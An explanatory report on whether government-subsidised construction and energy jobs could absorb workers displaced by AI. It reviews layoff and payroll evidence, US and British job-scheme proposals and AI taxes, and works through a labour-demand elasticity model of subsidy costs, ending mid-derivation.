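# Could subsidised construction and energy jobs absorb workers displaced by AI?

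## What is subsidised employment, and how many workers might AI displace?

Subsidised employment is work for which a government pays some or all of the wage. Governments have used it mostly in recessions, when few employers are hiring, and for groups who struggle to find work even in good years. Some politicians now argue that if AI takes over a large part of office work, the state could pay people to build the houses, power lines and railways that the country is short of. *Ro Khanna blames 'clueless' boomers for Gen Z booing AI* (Angelo, 2026) describes one such plan, by Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California who wants to offer federal jobs to displaced workers. A displaced worker here means someone who loses a job because AI now does the work.

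### Four ways to pay for a job

Suppose an insurer replaces a claims clerk with an AI system. The government could fund a job for her on a building site in four ways.

With a wage subsidy, a private firm employs the clerk and the government refunds part of the cost. If a roofing company pays her $40,000 a year and gets $16,000 back, the subsidy share, meaning the fraction of her wage cost that the government pays, is 40 percent. Mohr and Narayan (2026), in *Understanding policy responses to weak labor demand*, an overview from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, name the Work Opportunity Tax Credit as the largest American example, with about two million new hires a year. Employers can claim it when they hire from certain groups, such as people on food aid or long out of work. Its nominal rate is also 40 percent, but it generally applies only to the first $6,000 of wages, which caps it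 at $2,400, or 6 percent of the clerk's $40,000 wage.

With a direct public job, the city hires the clerk to insulate schools and pays her whole wage. The employer can also be a charity or other body that the government funds. The United States does something similar every ten years for the census, though it isn't intended as a jobs policy. The federal government hired more than 850,000 people for the 2010 census, when unemployment was high.

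A job guarantee requires the government to provide a paid public job to anyone who asks for one. Its budget therefore depends on how many people apply, whereas an ordinary public hiring scheme has a fixed budget that limits the number of posts. India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Act promised rural households at least 100 days of paid manual work a year. In the United States, a job guarantee remains a proposal.

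The last route is public works bought from contractors. The state pays a construction company to build a bridge, and the company hires whomever it needs. The government does not choose the clerk or promise her a job, and most of the money may go on steel, machines and people who already had work.

Public works jobs end when the project is finished, so economists usually count them in job-years. A job-year is one full-time job that lasts a year. A project that employs 200 people for three years yields 600 job-years, and either number may appear in a press release as "jobs".

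### Supported jobs and additional jobs

The number of supported jobs includes every job that a scheme pays towards, whichever of these tools it uses. Displaced workers as a group gain much less than this number suggests, because many of those jobs would have existed without the scheme. Their gain depends on the number of additional jobs, which exist only because of the scheme.

Suppose a state subsidises 100 hires at roofing firms. Fifty would have happened anyway because the firms already had vacancies to fill, so the subsidy spent on them is deadweight. In another 20 cases, a firm hired a subsidised worker instead of an unsubsidised one, which is substitution. The roofing firms, now busier, also hire ten people away from a window-fitting company that cannot replace them. This is crowding out, the loss of other employment because a scheme draws away workers, customers or funds. That leaves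 20 additional jobs out of 100 supported ones, so the additional share is 20 percent.

Those numbers are invented, and real estimates vary widely. Mohr and Narayan report that some studies of wage subsidies find modest gains in employment and that many find none. Substitution may still be worth subsidising if the worker who loses out finds another job in two weeks and the clerk would otherwise have searched for a year.

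The larger danger with direct public jobs is crowding out, where the scheme takes workers from other employers. This effect is greater if the scheme starts in a tight labour market than in a deep slump, when many people are out of work and other employers aren't hiring them. A city that creates a post for an unemployed clerk is unlikely to be paying for a hire that a private firm was about to make, though it may spend the grant on staff it would have hired anyway.

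### The labour market at the end of 2026

The low American unemployment rate is weaker evidence against displacement than it seems. Unemployment stood at 4.0 percent in November 2026, or 6.9 million people, according to the official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in a month and by a million over the year. Someone who loses an office job at 60 and stops looking does not count as unemployed, so the rate can miss displaced workers.

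Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, reads the same report as a sign that the economy is at or near full employment, with few unemployed people left to hire. If Weinberg is right, a large jobs scheme launched this winter would draw most of its workers from other employers.

Angelo reports that youth unemployment fell from a peak of 9.2 percent in 2025 to 7.6 percent in April 2026. That is still high, but if AI were steadily displacing entry-level workers, the rate should have risen.

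The most quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tallies the cuts US employers announce. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 cuts in November, 28 percent of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The count for the first eleven months of 2026 was 142,393, up from 54,694 a year earlier. The total since 2023 is 214,218, or about one job for every 800 people in the labour force.

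Employers give these reasons themselves, nobody checks them, and some announced cuts never happen. The monthly figures also vary widely, and October's was only 1,265. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, lists 16,807 November cuts at makers of consumer products and 15,790 in Ohio. Procter & Gamble, which is based there, said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. This one company's four-year plan probably accounts for much of the November jump, and product-supply jobs are more often in factories and warehouses than in offices.

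Employers announced 692,510 job cuts of all kinds through November, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. AI's share of the total has risen from about 5 to 21 percent, partly because cuts for all other reasons combined have halved.

### Canaries in the coal mine

Payroll records are better evidence than announcements. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to track employment before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the results each month in its *Canaries Dashboard*, which covers about 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million people in more than 730 occupations when ChatGPT came out.

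Each occupation gets an exposure score, roughly the share of its tasks that a language model could help a person finish in half the time. The economists sort occupations into five groups by this score and compare workers of the same age across the groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are near the bottom. If AI is replacing people, employment should fall in the more exposed groups after 2022 but not in the others.

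Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen relative to less exposed ones, but experienced workers show no comparable gap. The November 2025 version of the paper put the relative fall at 16 percent, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. An August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), gives a gap of 19 percent in June 2026, up from 15 percent a year earlier, on a measure without that adjustment. The update reports no economy-wide displacement.

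Employment of young people in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, while employment of the same age group in the other three rose by about 10 percent. From a starting level of 100, that leaves 89 against 110, a gap of 19 percent. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in those three groups, so it is not the share of young workers who were laid off. The fall came mainly through reduced hiring, with dismissals playing a smaller part. Most of the people affected therefore never had the job, and a scheme that required proof of a layoff would exclude them.

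Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the sample. If the country looked like the sample, and 60 percent of these young people worked in exposed jobs, an 11 percent fall would mean about 800,000 fewer of them in those jobs. This estimate is probably too high, because the sample is not representative and the gap in it is larger than in national surveys.

The economists are also cautious about attributing the gap to AI. It narrows once they account for education, and part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. With the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. Many critics blame the rise in interest rates instead. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that rates affect overall employment but find them a poor explanation for a drop concentrated in entry-level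 hiring. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than working alongside it.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested the finding on two public data sets. They measured how far young workers in exposed jobs had fallen behind, beyond any difference among older workers. Administrative records showed a relative fall of about 16 percent. The Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the unemployment rate, showed about 12 percent, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed. The survey estimate is fragile, because it shrank to about 2 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

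Meng and Chen then ran the administrative comparison on the years around the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions. Young people in what are now AI-exposed jobs saw relative falls of between 15 and 18 percent, as bad as the recent one, although AI could not have been the cause. This is a strong reason not to treat the recent numbers alone as evidence of an AI effect. However, the recent fall is unusually large for a period without a recession. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, but seem not to have this time. Meng and Chen conclude that the data are consistent with young people having weaker access to exposed jobs, but that they cannot attribute this to AI.

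Other evidence is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites studies that find similar damage to the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing weakens the case that AI is the cause, since ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that associates AI with rising employment across whole sectors. It also cites one by Tucker at the Census Bureau that finds less early-career hiring in exposed industries, though some of that decline may predate ChatGPT. The studies that Meng and Chen review include one that finds slower junior hiring at American firms that adopted AI, and a Danish one that finds no such decline it can link to adoption.

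### Forecasts and doubts

No job losses measured so far come near the best-known forecast. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Angelo overstates this forecast as half of all white-collar work, which would be a far larger loss. In November 2026, 6.9 million people were unemployed, a rate of 4.0 percent, which implies a labour force of about 170 million. Unemployment of 10 to 20 percent would therefore mean 10 to 27 million more people out of work than in that month.

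A year and a half into the five years, unemployment is 4.0 percent. Sceptics add that total layoffs are falling and that employers sound more forward-looking when they blame AI for job cuts than when they blame poor sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argued in October that the labour data did not support employers' claims. These arguments give good reason to doubt that mass displacement has already begun, but they are much weaker as a case about 2029. Firms can shrink for years by leaving posts empty before the decline shows up in layoff figures, and the AI systems on sale in 2029 will not be the ones that produced today's data.

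Much of the disagreement about how many workers AI will displace is over what firms will do with cheaper labour. If AI halves the cost of drawing up a contract, people may want more than twice as many contracts, which would keep lawyers busy, but if demand rises only slightly, some lawyers will lose their jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a small labour market with 300 human job seekers, 25 firms and AI systems that apply for the same posts at 70 percent of the human wage. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when customers responded weakly to lower prices, but hardly changed when they responded strongly, because firms expanded. Fofanah chose the parameters for illustration, and the model does not estimate effects in any real economy.

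In the simulation's main run, 94 percent of dismissed workers eventually found another job. Real displaced workers may do worse, but many will find work without any scheme. Fewer workers will therefore need a subsidised job at any given moment than have lost their jobs.

### Three scenarios

The evidence is too unsettled to support a single estimate. The scenarios below are assumptions, chosen to span the range from present data to the more pessimistic forecasts, and have no probabilities attached. Each gives the number of displaced workers who are out of work at the same time, on top of the 6.9 million people already unemployed. The last column assumes that all the displaced workers keep looking for a job.

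| Assumed scenario | Displaced workers without work | Share of the labour force | Resulting unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 million | 0.6 percent | about 4.6 percent |
| Middle | 5 million | 3 percent | about 7 percent |
| Large | 15 million | 9 percent | about 13 percent |

The small scenario is nearly five times the number of job cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023, and it might not show in the headline figures because of ordinary hiring. The middle one would look like a serious recession. The large one is in the lower half of Amodei's range and would push unemployment past the 10 percent peak that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The Works Progress Administration, the largest public hiring programme of the 1930s, employed 8.5 million people over eight years, when the US population was much smaller. All three scenarios leave out young people who never got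 a first office job because of AI, and who might well apply to the same schemes.

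## Which schemes have been proposed for workers displaced by AI?

Several members of Congress want the federal government to pay for jobs if AI destroys enough existing ones, but no such plan has become law. Most of the sponsors are Democrats, and they model their plans on the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal hiring programme. The plans differ on who would employ people and for how long, and only one of the main American plans sets a number of jobs. All of them would also pay for many things other than construction and energy work.

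### Khanna's million jobs

Ro Khanna's plan has the clearest numbers. Khanna (2026) set out a first version, the Future Workforce Administration, in a Fox News essay adapted from a February speech at Stanford. A modest wealth tax and a tax on the AI that businesses use to displace workers would help pay for it. In May he renamed it Work for America in the Wall Street Journal and proposed one million jobs, each lasting up to three years, for $62 billion a year. By August, *Rep. Khanna's 14-Point Plan for America* (2026) proposed one million jobs at $60,000 each, or $60 billion a year, which covers wages but not benefits, tools or supervisors.

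These would be direct public jobs in a national civil service, mainly for people at the start of their careers, so a claims clerk laid off at 50 might not be eligible. College and trade-school graduates would staff schools, parks and public projects, and some would work on research in fields such as clean energy and quantum computing. The February version also included teaching and caring for children and old people. A million posts is in the same range as the shortfall of young workers in AI-exposed jobs, which is at most 800,000 in the payroll data. But if everyone stayed for the full three years, only about 333,000 places would open up each year.

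Khanna's November essay, *America's Next New Deal* (2026), calls for taxing machines instead of workers, doubling housing construction and banning AI from replacing truck drivers and customer support staff, but it gives no figure for public jobs. In December he again urged Congress to tax AI, at an unofficial hearing on competition with China, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). He has also signed on to a colleague's bill, which is further along as legislation than his own plan.

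### Casar's job grants

The colleague is Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to the official record. The bill's co-sponsors are all Democrats.

The bill would set up a Work Protection Administration inside the Department of Labor, sharing its initials with the New Deal's Works Progress Administration. The agency would mostly award competitive grants to other employers, which would hire the workers themselves. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) lists states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions as eligible for the grants.

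According to PRIA's summary, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* would require grant-funded jobs to be full-time, defined as at least 30 hours a week, and to come with health cover comparable to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A human would have to do the main duties. Permanent jobs would get priority, and up to a fifth of the money each year could go on training.

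Casar argues for hiring people directly because training cannot help much when there are few jobs to train for. In his May 2026 essay *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, he compares such training to "offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic". The bill does not guarantee a specific number of jobs. The agency's budget would be whatever the tax on AI raised, so the tax is the most important part of the plan.

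### The AI tax

AI companies measure usage in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and bill large customers by the token. Casar's bill would tax each company either 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including certain sales to its own affiliates, whichever is higher. The token-based amount would be higher whenever the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, so the tax would still reach a company that gives its chatbot away inside another product and reports little AI revenue.

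Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so there may be no seller to tax. In that case, the company that runs the model would pay, but only if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs, and someone would have to decide whether it does. Khanna's February plan, which would tax only AI that displaces labour, would have needed such a judgement for every business customer.

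Casar's first reason for taxing AI in particular is that American tax law favours machines. An employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wage but none on the software that replaces the worker. Khanna cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that taxes on labour are about 30 percent, compared with about zero on digital tools. Acemoglu worries about what he calls so-so automation, where a machine is barely cheaper than the person it replaces and the country gains little from the switch. A tax of 3 percent would close about a tenth of the gap, so it would save only the jobs where AI is very slightly cheaper.

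The second reason is that a tax on AI use raises money as soon as the use begins, whereas a tax on profits raises nothing from an AI company that is losing money, even if its customers are already laying off workers.

Casar also wants the rate to follow unemployment. He says he wants to "create jobs at the same pace AI eliminates them", and he points to the Universal Service Fund, a charge on phone companies that pays for phones in poor households. Officials reset that charge every quarter to raise what the programme needs. The bill sets rates of 2 and 3 percent while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and raises them when unemployment is higher.

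The bill measures unemployment by U-4, which is the usual count plus discouraged workers, people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. U-4 would include some of the displaced workers whom the headline rate misses, though not those who retire early. The trigger also does not depend on why people are out of work, so AI companies would pay more in a recession that began with a banking crisis.

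Tying the money to unemployment also fits poorly with the bill's preference for permanent jobs. As unemployment fell, the tax rate would drop again and the fund would shrink. Cities that had hired teachers or repair crews with these grants would then have to find the wages elsewhere or lay people off.

At its starting rates the tax could support a modest programme, but replacing lost jobs one for one would take a rate many times higher. A firm that replaces a $60,000 worker with AI will spend less than $60,000 on the AI, or it would have kept the worker, so a 3 percent tax on that spending raises less than $1,800. It would take the tax from more than 33 such replacements to pay for one job at Khanna's wage. The rest of the money would have to come from AI use that displaces nobody. There is plenty of that, but to raise $60 billion a year at 3 percent, AI companies would need taxable sales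 of $2 trillion, far more than they have now. A rate high enough to replace every lost job would shrink the AI use it is charged on.

Casar says that slower AI adoption by big companies is partly the point of the tax, because it gives workers time to adjust. He answers the objection that the tax would help China by saying he has no interest in a race that leaves workers in both countries worse off. That answer will not satisfy people who think the race matters for military reasons.

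Other politicians would tax different things. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use, and that Senator Ron Wyden has proposed an excise tax and less generous tax treatment of data centres. Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax paid in shares, which would give the government half of each large AI company and pay dividends to the public. Within the industry, Amodei has suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of models, while admitting that it would be against his own interest.

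### Job guarantees

The plan from Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the most open-ended. She first introduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee in February 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out, and brought it back on 17 September 2026. Her office's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026) argues for it mostly by citing Black unemployment and low pay.

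The resolution would give every adult an enforceable legal right to a job. The federal government would fund the programme, and local governments and community groups would run it. Pay would start at $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026), or about $52,000 for a full-time year. The programme would be permanent, so it would grow in a slump and shrink in a boom without a new vote in Congress. Displaced workers would not have to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI, and graduates who had never had a job would also qualify.

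Economists at the Levy Economics Institute, a research centre at Bard College, have worked out the idea in the most detail. Their 2018 proposal offered $15 an hour plus benefits to anyone ready to work, again with federal money and local management. They see the scheme as a reserve of employed people from which private firms can hire by offering a little more than the guaranteed wage. Workers keep their work habits and references while they wait. The guaranteed wage also becomes the lowest that any employer can pay, which Pressley presents as a benefit, though it would raise costs for small firms that now pay less. At $25 an hour, the programme would also attract many people who already have jobs, making it much larger than the number of unemployed suggests.

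Senator Cory Booker and Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman, both New Jersey Democrats, want to test job guarantees first. The bill they reintroduced in February would set them up in up to 15 places with high unemployment, according to Booker's office (*Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot*, 2026). Watson Coleman argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that tunnels, bridges and water pipes go unrepaired because local governments lack the money to pay workers, and that people are willing to do the work. A pilot would show how many people would take the jobs at a given wage, which nobody yet knows for the United States.

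### Kelly's fund and the British placements

Mark Kelly, an Arizona senator, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026, with no co-sponsors. It would create an AI Horizon Fund. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), Congress would put in $30 billion at the start, which the fund would pay back from new taxes on digital advertising, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms. Kelly's office did not give Roll Call an estimate of how much the taxes would raise.

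The fund would provide grants for what the bill calls service-to-career pathways, which are paid placements leading into work that depends on human judgement, trust or physical presence. The bill sets no target for the number of placements. The fund would also support small businesses and pay for a large rise in unemployment benefits.

Gene Sperling, who ran the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, endorsed the bill. His statement in Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) singles out national service jobs, which he thinks could give young people the experience they used to get from entry-level office work. This aim is narrower than Casar's. Such a placement succeeds if the person moves on to an ordinary job, which requires those jobs to exist.

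Britain has moved beyond proposals, though its scheme is small and not aimed specifically at AI. As ministers described it in December 2025, the government would pay the full wage for six-month placements for people aged 18 to 21 who had spent 18 months on benefits and looking for work. The placements were for 25 hours a week at the minimum wage, with the first due in spring 2026 and a total of about 55,000 planned. Private firms could take part, so the scheme includes a 100 percent wage subsidy for private employers. An office worker dismissed last month, or a graduate who has been searching for a year, would not qualify.

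### How much of the work is building and energy?

None of these plans reserves a share of its jobs for construction or energy.

| Plan | Employer | Jobs and duration | Building and energy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna | Federal government | 1 million, up to three years each | Public projects and clean energy, alongside schools and parks |
| Casar | States, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions, colleges | No set number; permanent posts preferred | Housing and infrastructure, among 17 fields |
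| Pressley | Local programmes with federal money | Everyone who applies; no time limit | Transit and environmental work, alongside care |
| Kelly | Bodies that receive grants | No set number | Possible in jobs that need physical presence |
| Britain | Host employers | About 55,000, six months each | Possible, depending on the host |

Casar's 17 fields include child care, health, education and local news. A city could spend its whole grant on classroom assistants and meet every condition. That may be sensible, since a former office worker could probably start work in a school sooner than on a roof, and wages make up a larger share of a school's costs than of a bridge's. But a large jobs programme could therefore pass Congress and build very few houses.

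The building trades feature more in the training plans. Khanna wants to spend $75 billion over ten years on 1,000 new trade schools and technical centres that would teach welding, mechanics and electrical work. That is $7.5 billion a year, an eighth of the annual cost of his jobs programme. In his 2025 roadmap, Sen. Mark Kelly similarly recommended union-led apprenticeships and investment in energy and water systems.

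### Insurance instead of jobs

Economists including Robert Litan and Ioana Marinescu have proposed insurance-based plans. The government would replace part of the income displaced workers lose and leave them to find their next job themselves.

Kelly's bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of the old wage for 26 weeks. A bill Wyden introduced in October would double the duration to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Wage insurance instead makes up part of the lost pay for people who find work at lower wages. Litan and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed a version in 2001. If the clerk who earned $40,000 takes a job at $30,000, and the insurance covers half the gap, she gets $5,000 a year for a limited time. The payment starts only when she is back at work, so she has a reason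 to take a job soon.

Insurance is much cheaper per person. Kelly's benefit would pay the clerk $15,000 over 26 weeks, while three years in one of Khanna's jobs would cost $180,000 in wages, enough to pay the benefit to twelve clerks. Insurance would also waste less on people who would have found work anyway, because payments stop or shrink when they do. The comparison slightly favours insurance, though, because it leaves out the value of what the clerk would produce in the public job.

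The case for unemployment insurance is weaker if AI mainly closes off first jobs, as the payroll evidence so far suggests. Benefits depend on past earnings, and a 23-year-old whom no firm has hired has none. Insurance is also meant to support people until their next job. If a clerk's occupation and others like it are shrinking, 26 or even 52 weeks of benefits will run out before she finds one.

In a policy paper of October 2025, Anthropic sorted measures by how severe job losses become. Some, such as training grants, would make sense in almost any case. Help for displaced workers and taxes on AI use would follow if losses were moderate, and national wealth funds or new kinds of tax if they were fast and severe. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, also argues that uncertainty about the pace of job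 loss does not justify delay. That argument is persuasive for insurance, which costs little if nobody claims, but less so for public jobs, because a million of them would cost $60 billion a year whether or not AI had displaced a million people.

### Full employment, or leaving it to the market

Sperling's November essay "On AI: It's Full Employment, Stupid!" argues that full employment should be the goal. A government with that goal could use cheaper credit and ordinary public spending as well as job schemes, and would judge each by whether people who want work can get it. It would also have less reason to ask which layoffs AI had caused. But with unemployment at 4.0 percent, politicians can disagree about whether the goal has already been met.

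Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Mike Solon argue against such programmes, saying they idle workers. Part of the worry is that public jobs would draw workers away from private employers. People may look less for other work the longer a public job lasts, and many small employers would struggle to match three-year jobs at $60,000. The objection has much less force in a slump. Historians also have a good deal of evidence on what workers in the New Deal programmes produced, which is relevant here.

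Republicans have so far shown more interest in smaller measures. Osmonbekov describes a bill from two Republican and two Democratic senators that would improve the tracking of AI layoffs and study a rapid retraining programme. Another, sponsored by one House member from each party, would give employers a tax credit of 30 percent of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has proposed tax credits for hiring as well as training. His bill is meant to supply workers to the AI industry, so it would do little for a clerk who wanted to become an electrician.

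Democrats won the House in November, so the committees that hold Casar's bill will have Democratic chairs from January. All current bills lapse when the new Congress meets, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump can veto whatever passes. Fox News' *'Squad' member announces 'Majority Priorities'* (2026) reports that Pressley acknowledged this when she published her priorities for the new majority. The plans may matter more in the next presidential race. Roll Call calls Kelly a much-discussed candidate for 2028, and Khanna has not ruled out running.

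## How does a subsidy share translate into a number of jobs?

Khanna's May plan offered one million jobs for $62 billion a year, or $62,000 each. If the government paid only half of each wage, the same money would support two million jobs. Much of the appeal of partial subsidies comes from this doubling of supported jobs. But the number of additional jobs, those that would not exist without the subsidy, depends on how employers and workers respond, and it may well be lower than with full funding.

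### From a budget to a number of jobs

Let W stand for what a full-time worker costs an employer in a year, including payroll tax and benefits, and s for the subsidy share. The government pays s × W for each job, so

supported jobs = budget ÷ (s × W)

A budget of $62 billion, with W at $62,000, supports 1 million jobs at a subsidy share of 100 percent, 2 million at 50 percent and 3.3 million at 30 percent. These are job-years, so employing the same people for three years takes three times the budget.

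For a public job, W has to cover overhead and administration as well as pay. Mohr and Narayan count both among the costs that make public hiring expensive. If such costs add a quarter to the cost of each job, $62 billion pays for 800,000 people instead of a million. On public construction projects, the government also has to pay for materials and machinery, which a private firm receiving a wage subsidy buys itself.

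Multiplying the supported jobs by the additional share, a, gives the additional jobs. It follows that

cost per additional job = s × W ÷ a

If the state paid 40 percent of a $40,000 wage cost for each of the 100 subsidised hires at roofing firms in the earlier example, it spent $16,000 per hire, or $1.6 million in total. Of those hires, 20 were additional, so each additional job cost the state $80,000, twice the wage cost.

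At the same wage cost, each additional public job costs W divided by the share of public jobs that would not have existed otherwise. A partial subsidy creates more additional jobs per dollar only if a ÷ s is larger than that share. For the roofers a ÷ s is 0.5, so public hiring creates more of them per dollar if more than half of its jobs would not have existed otherwise.

### Predicting the additional share

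A simple model can predict the additional share from the labour demand elasticity, η (eta), which is the percentage rise in employment when labour becomes one percent cheaper for employers. Suppose the government pays a share s of the cost of every job in a small industry, old and new, and pay does not change. The employer's cost per worker falls from W to (1 − s) × W, and employment grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s)^η.

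If the industry has 100 workers, η is 0.5 and the subsidy share is 50 percent, it will end up with 141 workers. The government now pays half the wages of all 141, although 100 of them already had their jobs. The additional share is 41 ÷ 141, or 29 percent. In general,

a = 1 − (1 − s)^η

Each additional job then costs 1.7 times W (0.5 ÷ 0.29), or $106,000. The table shows the same calculation for other subsidy shares, with a budget of $62 billion, W at $62,000 and η at 0.5.

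| Subsidy share | Supported jobs | Additional share | Additional jobs | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 5.0 million | 11 percent | 530,000 | $117,000 |
| 30 percent | 3.3 million | 16 percent | 540,000 | $114,000 |
| 50 percent | 2.0 million | 29 percent | 590,000 | $106,000 |
| 75 percent | 1.3 million | 50 percent | 670,000 | $93,000 |
| Public job, if wholly additional | 1.0 million | 100 percent | 1,000,000 | $62,000 |

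As the subsidy share rises, the number of supported jobs falls and the number of additional jobs rises. A minister who wants to get more people into work should therefore choose a large subsidy, even though a small one would allow the government to report more supported jobs. The last row is a best case, because some public jobs replace posts that a city would have paid for itself.

The ranking holds only if η is below 1. If η is exactly 1, the additional share equals the subsidy share, so an additional job costs the government W at any subsidy share. If η is above 1, a partial subsidy costs less per additional job than even a wholly additional public job.

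The formula also helps explain why studies of the Work Opportunity Tax Credit often find no effect on employment. With η at 0.5, a credit that covers 6 percent of a clerk's wage should raise employment by about 3 percent, which is hard to detect when the group's employment also moves with the business cycle.

### Five small subsidies or one public job?

The economics website Econlib (2011) argued that a government with $50,000 to spend should pay $10,000 towards each of five private jobs instead of using the whole sum to create one public job.

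Suppose the private jobs also cost $50,000 a year, so the subsidy share is 20 percent. If η is 0.5, the additional share is 10.6 percent, and the five subsidies create about 0.53 additional jobs. The public job adds one if nobody would have funded it otherwise. On these assumptions, the government gets about half as many additional jobs from the five subsidies as from the one salary.

Econlib's advice holds if more than one in five of the subsidised jobs is additional, which in this model requires η to be above 1. It also holds if the city would have filled more than 47 percent of the public jobs anyway, or if those jobs draw people out of private jobs at that rate. If the private jobs cost $25,000 each, the subsidy share rises to 40 percent and the five subsidies yield 1.13 additional jobs, but those jobs add only about $28,000 to total wages, compared with $50,000 for the public job.

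The post also argues that customers test whether private work is worth doing, but nobody tests government work in the same way. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the payroll study of young workers, replied in the comments that maintaining a bridge or inspecting the water supply generally fails a market test even when it is very useful. His argument is the stronger one for infrastructure. Drivers seldom pay directly for a bridge, so we can infer little about its worth from the lack of a private buyer. His argument is weaker for housing, where buyers and tenants pay and a private market already exists.

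### How strongly employers respond

*The Own-Wage Elasticity of Labor Demand* (Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch, 2014) collects 1,334 estimates of η from 151 studies. Their average is 0.55 and their median 0.42, and 83 percent lie between 0 and 1. *Wage Elasticity of Labor Demand in the German Labor Market*, from the research institute of Germany's federal employment agency (IAB), reports a similar average of 0.43 across 705 German estimates.

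The true figure is probably lower than these averages. Economists expect employment to rise when labour gets cheaper, and journals favour clear results, so estimates near zero are less likely to be published. Lichter and colleagues found that the least precise studies tended to produce the largest elasticities, which is the pattern such selection would create. In an earlier draft, they corrected for this and arrived at a preferred value of about 0.25, with a range from 0.07 to 0.45. That is close to the 0.30 that Daniel Hamermesh, a labour economist, offered as a best guess in 1993. In the later draft, they no longer give a preferred value and argue that no single elasticity fits every kind of worker and industry.

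For a building subsidy, 0.25 is too low because it measures only the switch from machines and materials to people, with a firm's output held fixed. A subsidy also makes the product cheaper. If wages are a third of the cost of a house and the government refunds half of them, the house costs a sixth less to build, and some people who could not afford one will now buy. Cheaper labour may not lead to more power lines, because regulators and utilities decide how many to build.

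In the pooled estimates, the response is stronger in construction than in the economy as a whole, stronger for low-skilled workers by about 0.2, and stronger over periods long enough for firms to adjust. An η of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable middle value for housebuilding, and 0.25 a cautious one. At the cautious value, only 16 percent of the jobs supported by a 50 percent subsidy are additional, and each additional job costs 3.1 times W.

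### When workers are scarce

The calculation so far holds pay constant, which assumes employers can find as many workers as they want at the going rate. That is plausible for general labourers when unemployment is high, but much less so for skilled trades, since an electrician needs years of training and often a licence.

The labour supply elasticity, σ (sigma), is the percentage rise in the number of people willing and able to do a job when its pay rises by one percent. Let L be employment and P be pay, each as a multiple of its starting level. Employers' cost per worker is now (1 − s) × P, so they want L = [(1 − s) × P]^−η workers. The number of workers available at that pay is L = P^σ. Setting the two equal and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives

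ln L = −[ησ ÷ (η + σ)] × ln(1 − s)

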